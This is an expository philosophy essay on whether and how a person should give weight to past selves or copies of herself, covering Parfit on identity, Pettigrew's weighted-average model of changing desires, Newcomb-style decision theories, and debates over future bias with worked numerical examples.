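# Valuing past copies of oneself, and when doing so changes a decision

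## What does it mean to value a past copy of oneself?

To value a past copy of oneself is to give an earlier instance of oneself some weight in what one feels or does now. A woman does this when she feels sorry for the lonely child she was at nine, or finishes a degree partly because she once wanted it so badly. Philosophers have mostly discussed such attitudes as part of prudence, the care a person takes over her own life, and most of that discussion is about the future, such as providing for old age. Earlier selves also come up in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Some of its thought experiments feature a predictor, a being who foresees the agent's choices with great accuracy, and one way to do that is to build a copy of the agent and see what the copy does.

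A *past self* is the same person at an earlier time, with the beliefs and desires she had then. A *past copy* is any earlier instance of the agent or of its way of deciding. Past copies include every past self, the original from whom someone made a duplicate, and a simulation of the agent that a predictor ran last week. The *present self* is the agent at the moment of choice, with what it now knows and wants.

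### Connection instead of identity

One objection to the wider term is that a duplicate is arguably a different person from the original, and it is not obvious why anyone should care about a different person the way she cares about herself.

Derek Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) answers with a case taken from David Wiggins. A surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived the loss of half a brain, so if only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that the man had survived. But both worked. He cannot be both people, since they are two, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. Calling the operation his death also seems wrong: "How could a double success be a failure?" He is related to each of them just as he would have been if the other had never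 existed, and that would have counted as survival. Parfit concludes that this relation contains everything that matters in survival, and that it cannot be identity because one person can have it to two people at once.

For Parfit, the relation consists mostly of psychological links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a character trait. To describe memory without assuming that the person who remembers an experience is the one who had it, he defined "q-memory", an apparent memory that depends, in the way memories normally do, on an experience someone really had. Both products of the division q-remember the original's life, whether or not either is the original person. He then separated *connectedness*, which requires direct links, from *continuity*, which requires only overlapping chains of them. A man may remember being ten when he is forty,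 and being forty when he is eighty, but by then remember nothing of being ten. Parfit reserved "my past self" for connectedness and offered "ancestral self" for cases where only the chain remains. Being a past self is therefore a matter of degree. Two different selves can also share one past self, as the products of a division do.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, extended the argument to copies made by a machine. Moore and Gottlieb, in the lecture notes *Never forget where you came from*, sum up one such case by saying that there could be future people who are copies of me, who are not me, and for whom I have just as much reason for special concern. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, summarises the developed view as one on which connectedness and continuity matter whatever their cause. The view claims only that these links justify special concern for oneself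 if anything does. Butler and Swinburne thought that such links could not justify this concern without a deeper fact of identity, a conclusion that Parfit (1982) rejected as too strong.

This argument doesn't settle how to treat past copies, for two reasons. The first is that it doesn't fit a predictor's simulation well. Suppose the predictor scans an agent on Monday, runs the simulation on Tuesday, and meets the agent on Friday. The Friday agent remembers nothing from the simulation and carries out none of its intentions. Parfit required a chain of continuity to run in one direction in time, so the two products of a division are not continuous with each other. The same is true of the simulation and the Friday agent, which share a past self, the Monday agent, though neither is a past self of the other. If the agent has reason to care about the simulation, that reason has to come from some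 other relation, such as the fact that both decide in the same way.

The other difficulty is that Parfit's cases are about what a person should care about in her future, and the same verdict may not hold for her past. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. He imagines a dull suburban man, Daytime Mitty, whose body gets up every night and fights crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers the days, while Daytime Mitty never remembers the nights. Nighttime Mitty can properly regret what Daytime Mitty did, but Sider thinks Daytime Mitty has no self-interested reason to care how the nights go. Memory ties a later self to an earlier one, whereas anticipation and intention tie an earlier self to a later one. Even in ordinary lives, these ties may differ in strength and in what they justify. The Mitty case relies heavily on the reader's intuitions, but someone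 who disagrees with Sider about it can still accept the more modest point that a reason to save for one's old age does not automatically give one a reason to care about one's youth.

### Welfare, desires and standpoint

If a past self does count for something, it is still an open question what about it counts. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example that helps distinguish the possibilities. For years Blandine wanted to play in a band, but she has since lost that desire entirely and wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a new band and a university offers her a place.

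*Concern for past welfare* is caring how well or badly a past self's life went for that self. Blandine may hope that her years of practice were happy and wince at the memory of a cruel teacher. Even if this concern is strong, it may not help her with today's choice, because the lessons are over.

*Weight on past desires* means counting what a past self wanted when ranking today's options, while using today's beliefs. Blandine might think that having wanted a musical life for so many years gives her some reason to join the band, even though she no longer wants one. If she has just learned that the band will break up within a month, that reason is weaker, because her younger self wanted a career and the band won't give her one.

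*Deference to the past standpoint* means following the policy that a past self would have ranked highest, given the beliefs it had then. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each possible observation, so a present self who defers can still respond to new evidence. For example, young Blandine did not know whether any particular band would last, but she could have settled on "join if the band looks sound, otherwise study".

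In most problems, deferring to a past self changes nothing if the agent's desires have stayed the same. Write Pr(o) for the past self's probability of observing o, and V(o, x) for the value it expects if it observes o and then does x. The value of a policy is the sum, over all observations, of Pr(o) × V(o, what the policy prescribes for o). Each term depends on only one of the policy's instructions, so the past self can find the best policy by finding the best act for each observation separately. An agent would pick the same act after making the observation and updating on it. The acts can no longer be chosen separately when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent *would have done* after a different one. A past self may then favour a policy containing an instruction that looks plainly bad to the later self who has to carry it out. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*,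 an entry in an online reference work, likewise says that choosing policies and choosing acts after updating lead to the same acts in normal problems but can differ in some problems with predictors.

### When does the weight change the choice?

An attitude is *decision-relevant* in a problem if it changes which option ranks highest. A simple test shows whether giving weight to past desires is decision-relevant.

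Let the present self prefer option b to option a by an amount N, and let the past self prefer a to b by an amount P. Give the past self's ranking a weight w between 0 and 1 and the present self's ranking the remaining 1 − w. Pettigrew defends a more general rule of this type, a weighted average over past, present and future selves. In the two-self version, b gains (1 − w)N from the present self and a gains wP from the past self, so a comes out ahead only if

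wP > (1 − w)N, that is, only if w > N/(N + P).

To use invented numbers, Blandine prefers physics to the band by 6, and her younger self preferred the band to physics by 9. The threshold is therefore 6/15, or 0.4. Physics wins by 4.2 to 2.7 if her younger self's preference has a weight of 0.3, and the band wins by 4.5 to 3 if the weight is 0.5. If N were 18 instead of 6, the threshold would be two thirds, so her past preference would need more weight than her present one for the band to win.

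Often there is no threshold to cross. Suppose Blandine is choosing between two physics departments, and her younger self cared nothing about physics departments. Then P is 0, the formula gives 1, and her present preference wins unless she hands the whole decision to her past self. Or suppose one department is in a city with a lively music scene, which her younger self would have loved, and she now prefers the same city because the laboratory is better. The two selves agree, for different reasons, and giving the past one more weight only strengthens the case for the option she was going to take anyway. A person could believe she owes her past selves a great deal and go for years without facing a choice that this belief would change.

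Concern for past welfare fits the same test if P stands for how much better option a would make things for the past self. If no option affects the past self's welfare, P is again 0. Deference has no weight to adjust, so it changes the decision whenever the old policy prescribes something other than what the present self would choose.

The arithmetic for Blandine makes a large assumption: that the present self's 6 units of preference and the past self's 9 are measured in the same unit. Ordinary utility theory does not supply a common unit, because it allows all of an agent's utilities to be multiplied by any positive number without changing the agent's preferences. If young Blandine's utilities are multiplied by ten, P becomes 90 and the threshold drops from 0.4 to about 0.06, though neither self's preferences have changed. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether the utilities of different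 selves can be compared. One proposal he discusses, the zero-one rule, rescales each self's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the band and physics were the only outcomes, N and P would both be 1 and the threshold would always be one half, regardless of how strongly each self felt. That seems a serious drawback. Conclusions about the cases in which the weight makes no difference are more secure, because rescaling never turns agreement or indifference into disagreement.

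### Newcomb's problem and four theories of choice

Illustrating deference requires a different kind of example and some decision theory. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, and Newcomb's problem is the standard illustration of why.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday a predictor, often called Omega, put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

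Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Nothing she does now can affect whether the opaque box is full. If she thinks it is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Taking one box would mean a 99 per cent chance of $1 million, or $990,000 in expectation. Taking both would mean that the opaque box is probably empty, with an expected payoff of only $11,000, so she takes one box.

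In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Once she has seen the million, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* emphasizes that followers of CDT and EDT now both take the two boxes, so they rarely see the second box full.

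Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai invented, gives a different answer. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best by its *prior* beliefs, the ones it held before it observed anything. Before the agent looks, the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. So an agent that follows UDT and sees a full box takes only that box and leaves the visible thousand dollars. UDT turns deference to the past standpoint into a general theory of choice, though the prior need not be one that any actual past self ever held.

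Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the same act for a different reason. Its follower chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. If the predictor made its forecast by running that procedure, she treats her choice as fixing the forecast too. On this view, the past copy matters because her decision also happens there, and she need not care how the copy fares. FDT still lacks a worked-out account of what would be true if a procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in favour of the theory, grants that a full specification would need one.

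In criticising the case for FDT, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that nearly everyone who takes one box in the transparent problem leaves with a million dollars and that most of those who take both leave with a thousand. He still holds that taking both is rational, since it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one to anyone actually facing the choice. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge an act by what it yields in the situation at hand, or to judge a whole pattern of behaviour by how someone who follows it fares across the situations it leads to. The same disagreement is sharper in the counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for money on account of a prize the agent might have won had a coin landed the other way.

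Deferring to a past self changes an EDT follower's decision in the transparent problem but not in the opaque one, where she takes one box anyway. It changes a CDT follower's decision in both, provided that the past self comes from before the prediction, when settling on a policy could still have caused the predictor to fill the box. Giving weight to past desires doesn't change the decision in either version. The past and present selves both want money, and on today's beliefs both desires favour the same choice. Someone who wants to defend leaving the thousand dollars behind therefore cannot do it by caring more about what her past self wanted, because when she can see that the box is full, that desire is a reason to take the thousand as well.

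## Does it matter now how a past self fared?

A woman who feels sorry for the lonely child she was at nine can do nothing for that child now, so her concern for her past welfare seems unable to change any of her choices. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) quotes Moller's claim that favouring the future over the past is "essentially a matter of our attitudes and not our actions". The blog post *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007) questions whether a preference about past pain could be more than a feeling such as relief, since no possible choice would reveal it.

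People seem able to have preferences about things they cannot choose. Most people prefer that the First World War had not happened, as Dougherty (2015) points out in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*. But a real preference can still make no difference to what anyone does, and this is the main point of the objection that the past is fixed.

### The hospital case

The standard example comes from Parfit. You wake up in hospital and can't remember whether you have had your operation. The operation is so painful that staff give patients a drug afterwards to make them forget it. A nurse tells you that you either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Karhu (2022) notes in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?* that many people would hope to have had the ten-hour operation yesterday.

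*Future bias* is the preference, other things being equal, for one's pains to lie in the past and one's pleasures in the future. It comes in degrees. Suppose an hour of past pain matters to the patient as much as c hours of future pain. If c is 1, she is *temporally neutral* and should hope for the one-hour operation. If c is below 0.1, ten hours of past pain matter less to her than one hour of future pain, so she hopes for the ten-hour operation. If c is 0, her bias is absolute. Dougherty finds absolute bias odd, because someone who had it would not care whether her childhood had been full of friends or full of bullies. Anyone with a c between 0 and 1 is future-biased but still cares somewhat about past welfare.

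Before either date, a future-biased patient would choose one hour of surgery on the later date over ten hours on the earlier one. Once the earlier date has passed, she hopes she has already had the ten hours. This reversal looks harmless if she can't act on that hope.

### Insuring against pain

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a patient who can act on her future bias in a way that leaves her worse off. She is also averse to risk, so in a fifty-fifty gamble she will accept a slightly worse average to bring the good and bad outcomes closer together.

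On Monday she learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, each equally likely. The early course is four hours on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. Any operation will leave her with amnesia for several days, though she can always see the date. On Monday someone offers her a pill that takes 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and adds 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday comes the offer of a second pill, which adds 30 minutes on the early course and takes off 30 on the late one. In minutes of pain over the whole week, her prospects are:

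| Pills taken | Early course | Late course | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 180 | 120 | 240 |
| First only | 271 | 211 | 60 | 241 |
| Second only | 330 | 150 | 180 | 240 |
| Both | 301 | 181 | 120 | 241 |

On Monday the first pill halves the gap between the courses but adds one minute of expected pain, which Dougherty supposes she is willing to accept. By Wednesday the four hours of pain on Tuesday, if they happened, are over. If she doesn't care about past pain, she now counts 31 minutes for the early course and 211 for the late one, so she hopes she is on the early course, which she feared more on Monday. The second pill changes these figures to 61 and 181, narrowing the gap from 180 minutes to 120 without changing the average, so she takes it too. Whichever course she is on, she has one more minute of pain than if she had refused both pills, with no benefit in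 return.

Even if she knows on Monday that she will take the second pill on Wednesday, she still has reason to take the first. She is then choosing between the last two rows of the table, and the first pill makes the gap 60 minutes smaller while adding one minute of expected pain.

She would avoid the trap if she cared more about Tuesday's pain. If she gives past pain the weight c, the early course counts on Wednesday as 240c + 31 minutes, and the second pill narrows the gap between the courses only if c is below 0.625. Above that figure, the pill widens the gap and she refuses it. Her concern for past welfare therefore affects her decision, even though no pill she takes on Wednesday can change what happened on Tuesday. This is because she doesn't know which past she had, and how much she minds each possible past affects which risks are worth insuring against. With operations of other lengths,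 one could build a similar trap for anybody whose c is below 1.

### Is the bias to blame?

Dougherty takes the lost minute as evidence against future bias. The argument works only if risk aversion is rational, which Greene and Sullivan deny in the case of pain. On the usual theory, someone who prefers a certain, moderate pain to an even chance of no pain or twice as much must think the doubled pain is more than twice as bad, and it isn't. Podgorski replies that the same choices could come from an attitude to risk itself, with no mistaken view about how bad the pain is. That reply seems right, but it makes Dougherty's argument depend on a disputed view about risk.

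A second weakness is the inference from the irrationality of the pair of attitudes to the irrationality of one of them. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023) accepts that the combination is irrational but denies that either attitude has to be. It is fine to prefer watermelon to cake, or cake to mince, or mince to watermelon, but not to have all three preferences at once. To blame future bias, Dougherty needs the principle that preferences permissible separately are also permissible together, unless it is intuitively clear why they clash. Here the reason seems fairly clear, because the bias changes which course counts as the bad outcome, and a cautious patient then accepts extra pain to insure against each in turn.

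It is also uncertain whether a loss spread over several days shows irrationality. The patient controls only the first pill on Monday and only the second on Wednesday. Defenders of time-slice rationality, who assess an agent at each time by her attitudes at that time, can say she chose correctly twice. Podgorski adds that ordinary changes of taste expose people to the same kind of loss. Someone who likes apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday will pay to swap an orange for an apple and then pay to swap back. Tarsney has constructed cases that do not rely on risk aversion, but they require a time machine or a prediction instead.

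### A fixed price for an hour of pain

Dougherty's later argument doesn't involve pills. He imagines Victoria, for whom five hours of past pain or pleasure matter as much as one hour of the same in the future, so c is 0.2. She has volunteered to clear rubbish from a riverbank, a job she hates, and decides on Saturday that five unpleasant hours would be enough. On Sunday she works the five hours and is about to go home when she notices that they are now in the past. She now counts them as equivalent to giving up only one future hour, so she goes back to work. If she kept reasoning this way, she would have to work 25 hours before she considered it enough.

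Then she eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay what the meal is worth to them. Beforehand she expects 50 minutes of pleasure, values each minute at a dollar, and takes out $50. Afterwards she values that past pleasure only as much as ten minutes of future pleasure, so she leaves $10.

Dougherty thinks that Victoria should value an hour's pleasure or pain at a fixed rate in other goods, whether the hour is past or future. If so, she should not be future-biased. If a minute of future pleasure is worth exactly a dollar to her, the fixed rate makes a minute of past pleasure worth a dollar too. She is then indifferent between the future minute and the dollar, and between the dollar and the past minute. Consistency requires her to be indifferent between the two minutes as well, but a future-biased person prefers the future one.

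The logic is simple, so the dispute is about the fixed rate. A defender of future bias can say that Victoria ought to pay more for a meal she has yet to enjoy, and Dougherty accepts that someone might reasonably keep the bias and reject the rate. He claims only that the examples should make such a person less confident, and some examples do this better than others. Paying $10 after a meal seems strange mainly because Victoria had settled on $50 before it, and Dougherty objects to the change rather than to the lower figure. His argument therefore also depends on a rational requirement that links one time to another, which the time-slice view rejects.

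The riverbank case is more useful as a reply to the objection that attitudes to the past make no difference to decisions. Victoria cannot change the five hours she has already worked, whether she goes home or continues. But she goes home if she is neutral between past and future discomfort, and picks up more litter if she is future-biased, because what she still owes depends on how much her past discomfort counts. This holds only if she measures her duty by how much it burdens her. If she had simply promised five hours, her attitude to past discomfort would make no difference.

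Past suffering can affect what we owe other people in the same way. In Karhu's example, Amy had five hours of painful surgery yesterday and Betty will have four hours later today. Each will have another five hours tomorrow, and one dose of a drug could spare one of them an hour of tomorrow's pain. Karhu expects almost everyone to give the dose to Amy, whose total is larger, although Betty has more pain ahead.

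### Reasons to care less about the past

Our inability to affect the past, which might seem the most likely justification for future bias, can't be what makes past pain matter less, because people dread a future pain they know to be inevitable about as much as one they might avoid. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* describes an experiment by Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney that supports the same conclusion. Future bias weakened when participants considered hypothetical choices that could affect the past, but a significant amount remained.

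Other philosophers appeal to the passage of time. If there is an objective present and it moves, a future pain is approaching and a past one is receding. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage* reports an experiment on whether believing that time passes explains future bias. Participants imagined being an astronaut who had discovered either that time really passes or that it doesn't, depending on the condition. The ship's food dispenser made bland meals except once, when it produced the astronaut's favourite or most disliked meal. Participants answered questions about when they would prefer that meal to occur, then said how likely they thought it was that our own universe matched the description. The results did not fit the hypothesis that the belief explains the bias. Participants did give more future-biased answers when they imagined that time passes, but the paper attributes this to feelings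 that may come with imagining it. Results about an imagined unpleasant meal may not carry over to ten hours of surgery, and no finding about the causes of the bias could by itself justify it.

Karhu thinks that the passage of time is irrelevant. Suppose that tomorrow you will travel back to the year 1350 and undergo ten hours of agony on arrival. That pain lies centuries in the past, but that makes it no less dreadful. People instead discount pain in their *personal* past, the part of their life they have already lived, so Karhu looks for a justification for this in how a person relates to her earlier and later selves.

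Karhu proposes that a person has a self-interested reason to care about later selves but not earlier ones, because later selves' mental states depend on the present self's. If you learned that tonight you would be vaporised and an exact duplicate would appear in your bed by pure chance, that would be almost as bad as dying. If you learned instead that you are such a duplicate, and that your predecessor was vaporised last night, the news would be unsettling but not nearly as bad.

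Karhu also uses the case of a man whose brain a surgeon divides between two bodies. Before the operation, the man has full self-interested concern for each of the resulting people, Lefty and Righty. Karhu assumes that if you have such concern for someone, you should give that person's interests about as much weight as they do. If people also had this concern for their past selves, Lefty would have it for the original man, and so would have to share the man's concern for Righty. Lefty would then mind Righty's coming pain about as much as his own, which Karhu finds absurd.

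The argument's weak point is its assumption about shared interests. Lefty could care a great deal about how the original man's life went for him without sharing the man's interest in what happens to Righty afterwards. The argument does not rule out concern that is limited to past welfare. Podgorski accepts that the dependence runs one way but doubts that it is a reason for concern. A teacher's beliefs shape her students' beliefs, but it does not follow that she should care more about her students than about the people who taught her.

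Even if Karhu is right, only self-interested concern disappears. He leaves room for sympathy with a past self, as one might have for a friend, and sympathy may treat time differently. Parfit imagined an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of great pain, and a day later hears that the pain is over and she is dead. In the exile's place, Parfit would not have been relieved on her behalf. A woman who felt this way about her nine-year-old self would not find the child's loneliness any less sad because it was over. It is unclear whether people generally feel this way about others. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson asked how much someone should be paid for work, and found that people awarded more for future work than for past work only when the work was their own. But Greene and colleagues, and Wheeler in a University of Chicago dissertation, found future bias about other people's experiences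 too.

Podgorski surveys the debate and finds no strong argument that reason requires future bias, and thinks its defenders can at most hope to show that it is permissible. The arguments from bad trades against it depend on contested claims about how an agent's attitudes at one time should relate to her attitudes at another. The case against future bias therefore depends heavily on an older complaint, that the difference between past and future is arbitrary and gives no reason to prefer one pain to another. This complaint has force only if preferences need reasons, which followers of Hume deny. If Podgorski is right, someone who minds an hour of past pain as much as an hour of future pain is making no evident mistake. Whether the patient who hopes she had the ten hours of pain yesterday is mistaken depends largely on whether she needs a reason for her hope.

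## Should desires one has given up still count?

The hospital patient cannot do anything today to change how much yesterday's operation hurt. Desires are different because many of them concern a later time, when the person may have stopped caring. If a girl of fifteen wants to be a musician at thirty, what she does at thirty settles whether that desire is fulfilled.

When he was young, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to try to write poems. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare imagined having wanted, as a small boy, to drive railway engines. Years later, when he has a degree in classics and is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, somebody offers him a job as an engine driver. Hare asked whether he ought to give the boy's ambition any weight.

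Richard Brandt, another moral philosopher, thought it would be strange for someone choosing for himself to go partly by what he had wanted ten years earlier. He used this as an objection to the kind of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's desires, which seems unable to explain why it would be strange. Pettigrew turns Brandt's remark into the principle that every past self gets zero weight in every decision. Under this principle, Blandine, who has given up music for physics, could treat her old desire as evidence about what she will want later, but she could not give it any weight in itself. Since the principle covers all decisions, one case in which someone may reasonably give a past self some weight is enough to refute it.

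### Desires that lapse

Many abandoned desires don't need to be weighed against later ones. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, imagines ordering a huge dinner and wanting dessert to follow, although by the end of the meal he will be too full to want it. His desire may be *conditional on its own persistence*, meaning that he wants dessert only if he still wants it when it comes. If so, he already prefers to go without dessert if he is full, and he will be full in both of the futures open to him, so his desires before and after the meal don't conflict.

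Bricker's other example is a man who has devoted his whole life to writing a masterpiece and becoming famous after his death. Just as he finishes the book, he catches a fatal disease. His last act will be either to send the manuscript to a publisher or to leave it where nobody will ever find it. He now decides, calmly and on reflection, that he cares nothing about posthumous fame and would rather not publish. Bricker suggests asking how the writer would have responded in his youth to a proposal to leave the decision to an older self with different values. He would surely have refused, so his desire was not conditional and his selves really are in conflict.

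If prudence means treating all the times of one's life alike, the dying author has to take his earlier desire into account. Bricker contrasts this with *future-directed prudence*, under which only present and future desires count, and which clearly favours leaving the book unpublished. Bricker does not say whether prudence in either sense is rational. The example therefore shows that the author's past and present desires conflict, but not that he has a reason to care about the past one.

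This distinction explains some of the appeal of Brandt's view. Hare's boy probably pictured himself enjoying the engine. If he wanted the job only if he would enjoy it, the scholar can turn it down without frustrating the boy's desire. This is uncertain because a small boy might deny that he could ever grow out of trains while having little idea of what growing up is like. But Parfit says his own desire was unconditional, so Brandt needs another reason to dismiss it.

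A desire can be satisfied after it no longer exists, so desires someone has given up can't be dismissed as impossible to satisfy. Macintosh (1993) explains why in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*. Suppose that wanting something always included wanting to still want it when it happens. A man who wants his family to inherit his money would then want to be dead, so that they inherit, and also alive, so that he still wants them to. Wills and life insurance make sense only if people can want things for a time when they will no longer want anything.

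Macintosh thinks that a rational agent should choose by the preferences she has now. If she prefers films to a house today and will later prefer the house, she can't choose by both preferences, because she would have to rank each option above the other. He is arguing against the view that one must always serve foreseen preferences as well as current ones, but the same argument would apply to past preferences. It rules out obeying both selves in full but allows a compromise, since an average weighted by how strongly each self feels will never rank each option above the other. He also asks why it should matter to someone now that she later gets what she doesn't now care about. Anyone who wants to count past desires has to answer this challenge too, and it is harder to meet than the first.

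### Averaging over selves

Bricker's compromise is to calculate the value of an outcome for a whole life by adding up how much the person values it at each time and dividing by the length of the life. He divides because a plain sum can rank options wrongly when they differ in how long the person lives. For example, a man of fifty with incurable cancer can either die now or live through a final year of decline. At every time in his life he rates dying now at 101 and the extra year at 100. With one self for each year, the sum for dying now is 50 × 101 = 5,050, and the sum for the extra year is 51 × 100 = 5,100. The extra year has the higher sum only because one more self rates it, even though he has always thought it the worse option. The averages are 101 and 100, which match his own ranking.

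A plain average is harsh on the dying author. Suppose that for forty years he wanted his book published, with a strength of 5 units each day, and on his last day he wants it unpublished, with a strength of 50. Forty years is about 14,600 days, so the total is about 73,000 to 50 in favour of publishing, and a last change of mind could hardly ever win, however strong it was.

Pettigrew uses a weighted average instead. He compares a person to a company whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is its chief executive, who decides on behalf of all of them until the next self takes over. If the executive does a, the value of that option is

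V(a) = Σ P(s, if a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)].

Here, s is one full way things could go, including what she would value at each time. P(s, if a) is the probability the *present* self gives to s if she does a. Uᵢ(s) is how highly self i rates what happens in s, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. She should choose the option with the highest V.

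Pettigrew's formula averages the desires of all the selves but uses only the present self's beliefs. His reason is that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, and the present self's beliefs already take account of the evidence that earlier selves had. The other selves therefore can't complain if she acts on her best estimate of the facts, though they could if she consulted only her own desires.

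Past selves fit into this formula more easily than future ones. Krister Bykvist, whose 2003 paper on past preferences Pettigrew cites, gives the example of someone deciding whether to marry who knows she will come to prefer whichever option she rejects. The formula compares the married self's rating of marriage with the single self's rating of single life, and these ratings come from two possible people. An agent who remembers what she used to want doesn't have this problem with her past, because the same past self rates both options.

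### Blandine's threshold

Blandine's choice needs some invented numbers. The earlier two-self calculation left out her future and any doubt about the band. Suppose now that her selves rate the outcomes as follows, on a common scale:

| | Band lasts | Band folds | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger self | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Present self | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Later self | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Each figure in the last row belongs to the later self she would become in that outcome. If the band lasts, she recovers some of her old love of music. She thinks the band has an even chance of lasting. Let the later self have a weight of 0.25, the younger self w, and the present self the remaining 0.75 − w. Then

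V(physics) = 8(0.75 − w) + 8(0.25) = 8 − 8w,

V(band) = 5w + 2(0.75 − w) + 4(0.25) = 2.5 + 3w.

The two options are equal when w is 0.5. She should study physics if w is lower and join the band if it is higher. At the threshold, her younger self counts for twice as much as her present self, which is a lot of weight to give a desire she has lost. But if she had only become less keen on music, and now rated being in a band at 7 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to about 0.29.

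The formula does not include Blandine's old beliefs, so the threshold stays at 0.5 even if young Blandine was 90 per cent sure that any band of hers would last. If present Blandine used that figure, the threshold would drop to 0.34.

Using only today's beliefs can favour an option that neither the past nor the present self would choose by its own beliefs. Pettigrew has an example about two people that works equally well for two selves. A film called *Washington* is showing, and it could be a life of the president or a modern political drama. A woman used to rate dramas at 3 and biographies at −5, and now she rates them the other way round. Staying at home has always been worth 0 to her. In the past she would have been 75 per cent sure that the film was a drama, and today she is 75 per cent sure that it is a biography. By its own beliefs, each self gives going to the cinema an expected value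 of 1. But if the two selves have equal weight, the average rating is −1 whichever kind of film it is, so she should stay at home.

Going out is worth −3 to her past self by today's beliefs, because it would probably mean sitting through a biography. If she gives that self any weight above a quarter, she stays in. Counting a past desire can therefore reverse a choice that both selves would have made, if they would have based it on different beliefs.

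The example also exposes a weakness in Pettigrew's rule, which he grants can give different answers depending on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the outcome is described only as "seeing *Washington*", both selves rate it at 1, the average is 1, and she should go. The finer description seems better here, because the selves disagree about which film they want to see. A defender of the rule still has to say how fine the description should be in general.

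### A priest at the deathbed

The formula does not fix the weights, so it is compatible with Brandt's view that past selves should get no weight. A case that Brandt credits to Parfit and James Griffin looks like a counterexample. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death with dignity and without the comfort of believing in an afterlife. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. He has only minutes to live, so he will not change his mind again. If past values count for nothing, he should send for the priest, and many people are uncomfortable with that conclusion.

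Brandt answered that Bill's new desire is not "ideal", so one should ignore it. Pettigrew points out that if Brandt ignores Bill's past values because they are past, and his present ones because they are not ideal, Bill has no values left to decide by and may do whatever he likes.

Pettigrew doesn't think the case refutes Brandt either, because he doubts that Bill's values have changed. Someone who is afraid of flying may be nearly certain that the plane won't crash and still take a much longer journey by land, because her fear keeps her from acting on her beliefs. Bill's terror may likewise be tempting him to act against his values. If so, he is still an atheist who cares more about integrity than comfort, and his *present* values are enough to show that he should not call the priest. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change in preferences, and on their account Bill would be a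 counterexample to Brandt. Pettigrew objects that a person whose preferences had simply changed would not feel torn.

He supports this diagnosis with a second case. Brenda, an atheist who loves art, sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a weekend trip to the Vatican. It moves her so much that she goes back every day and comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Few people would object to calling one, although she could have been an atheist for as long as Bill was. The contrast suggests that Bill's terror is what troubles people about his case. But it doesn't show that Brenda's past has no weight, since her new faith might outweigh it.

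Bricker's author is a better test for Brandt than Bill is. The author is calm when he stops caring about fame, so Brandt can't dismiss his change of mind as the result of temptation, as he did with Bill. The example still doesn't settle the matter, because some people will feel that the author would wrong his younger self by letting the book disappear, and others will feel that it is his book and his decision.

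### What earlier selves gave up

Pettigrew's own argument against Brandt starts with two people, Roshni and her grandmother. The grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later put aside her own painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. She has recently died. Roshni knows that her grandmother wanted her to go to university, though her grandmother never said so. Roshni would otherwise lean slightly against going, but she gives her grandmother's wish enough weight that she decides to go. It would be odd to tell her that this was a mistake because her grandmother is dead.

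Roshni's reasoning rests on two ideas. The first is that it is reasonable to want to do some good for a person who made sacrifices for you. The second, more controversial idea is that you can do good for the dead by bringing about something they valued throughout their lives, provided it was permissible to value it. Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for a person will reject the second idea. If the second idea is correct, past welfare is less fixed than past pain, because what Blandine does today can affect how well things went for her younger self.

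Blandine's younger selves also gave up time with their friends to practise and study, partly so that she could earn a living if music didn't pay. Without that work she would have no offer from a physics department. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their wishes some weight, for the same reason that Roshni may consider her grandmother's. This also answers Macintosh's question. What a past self wanted can matter to someone who no longer wants it, as a benefactor's wishes can.

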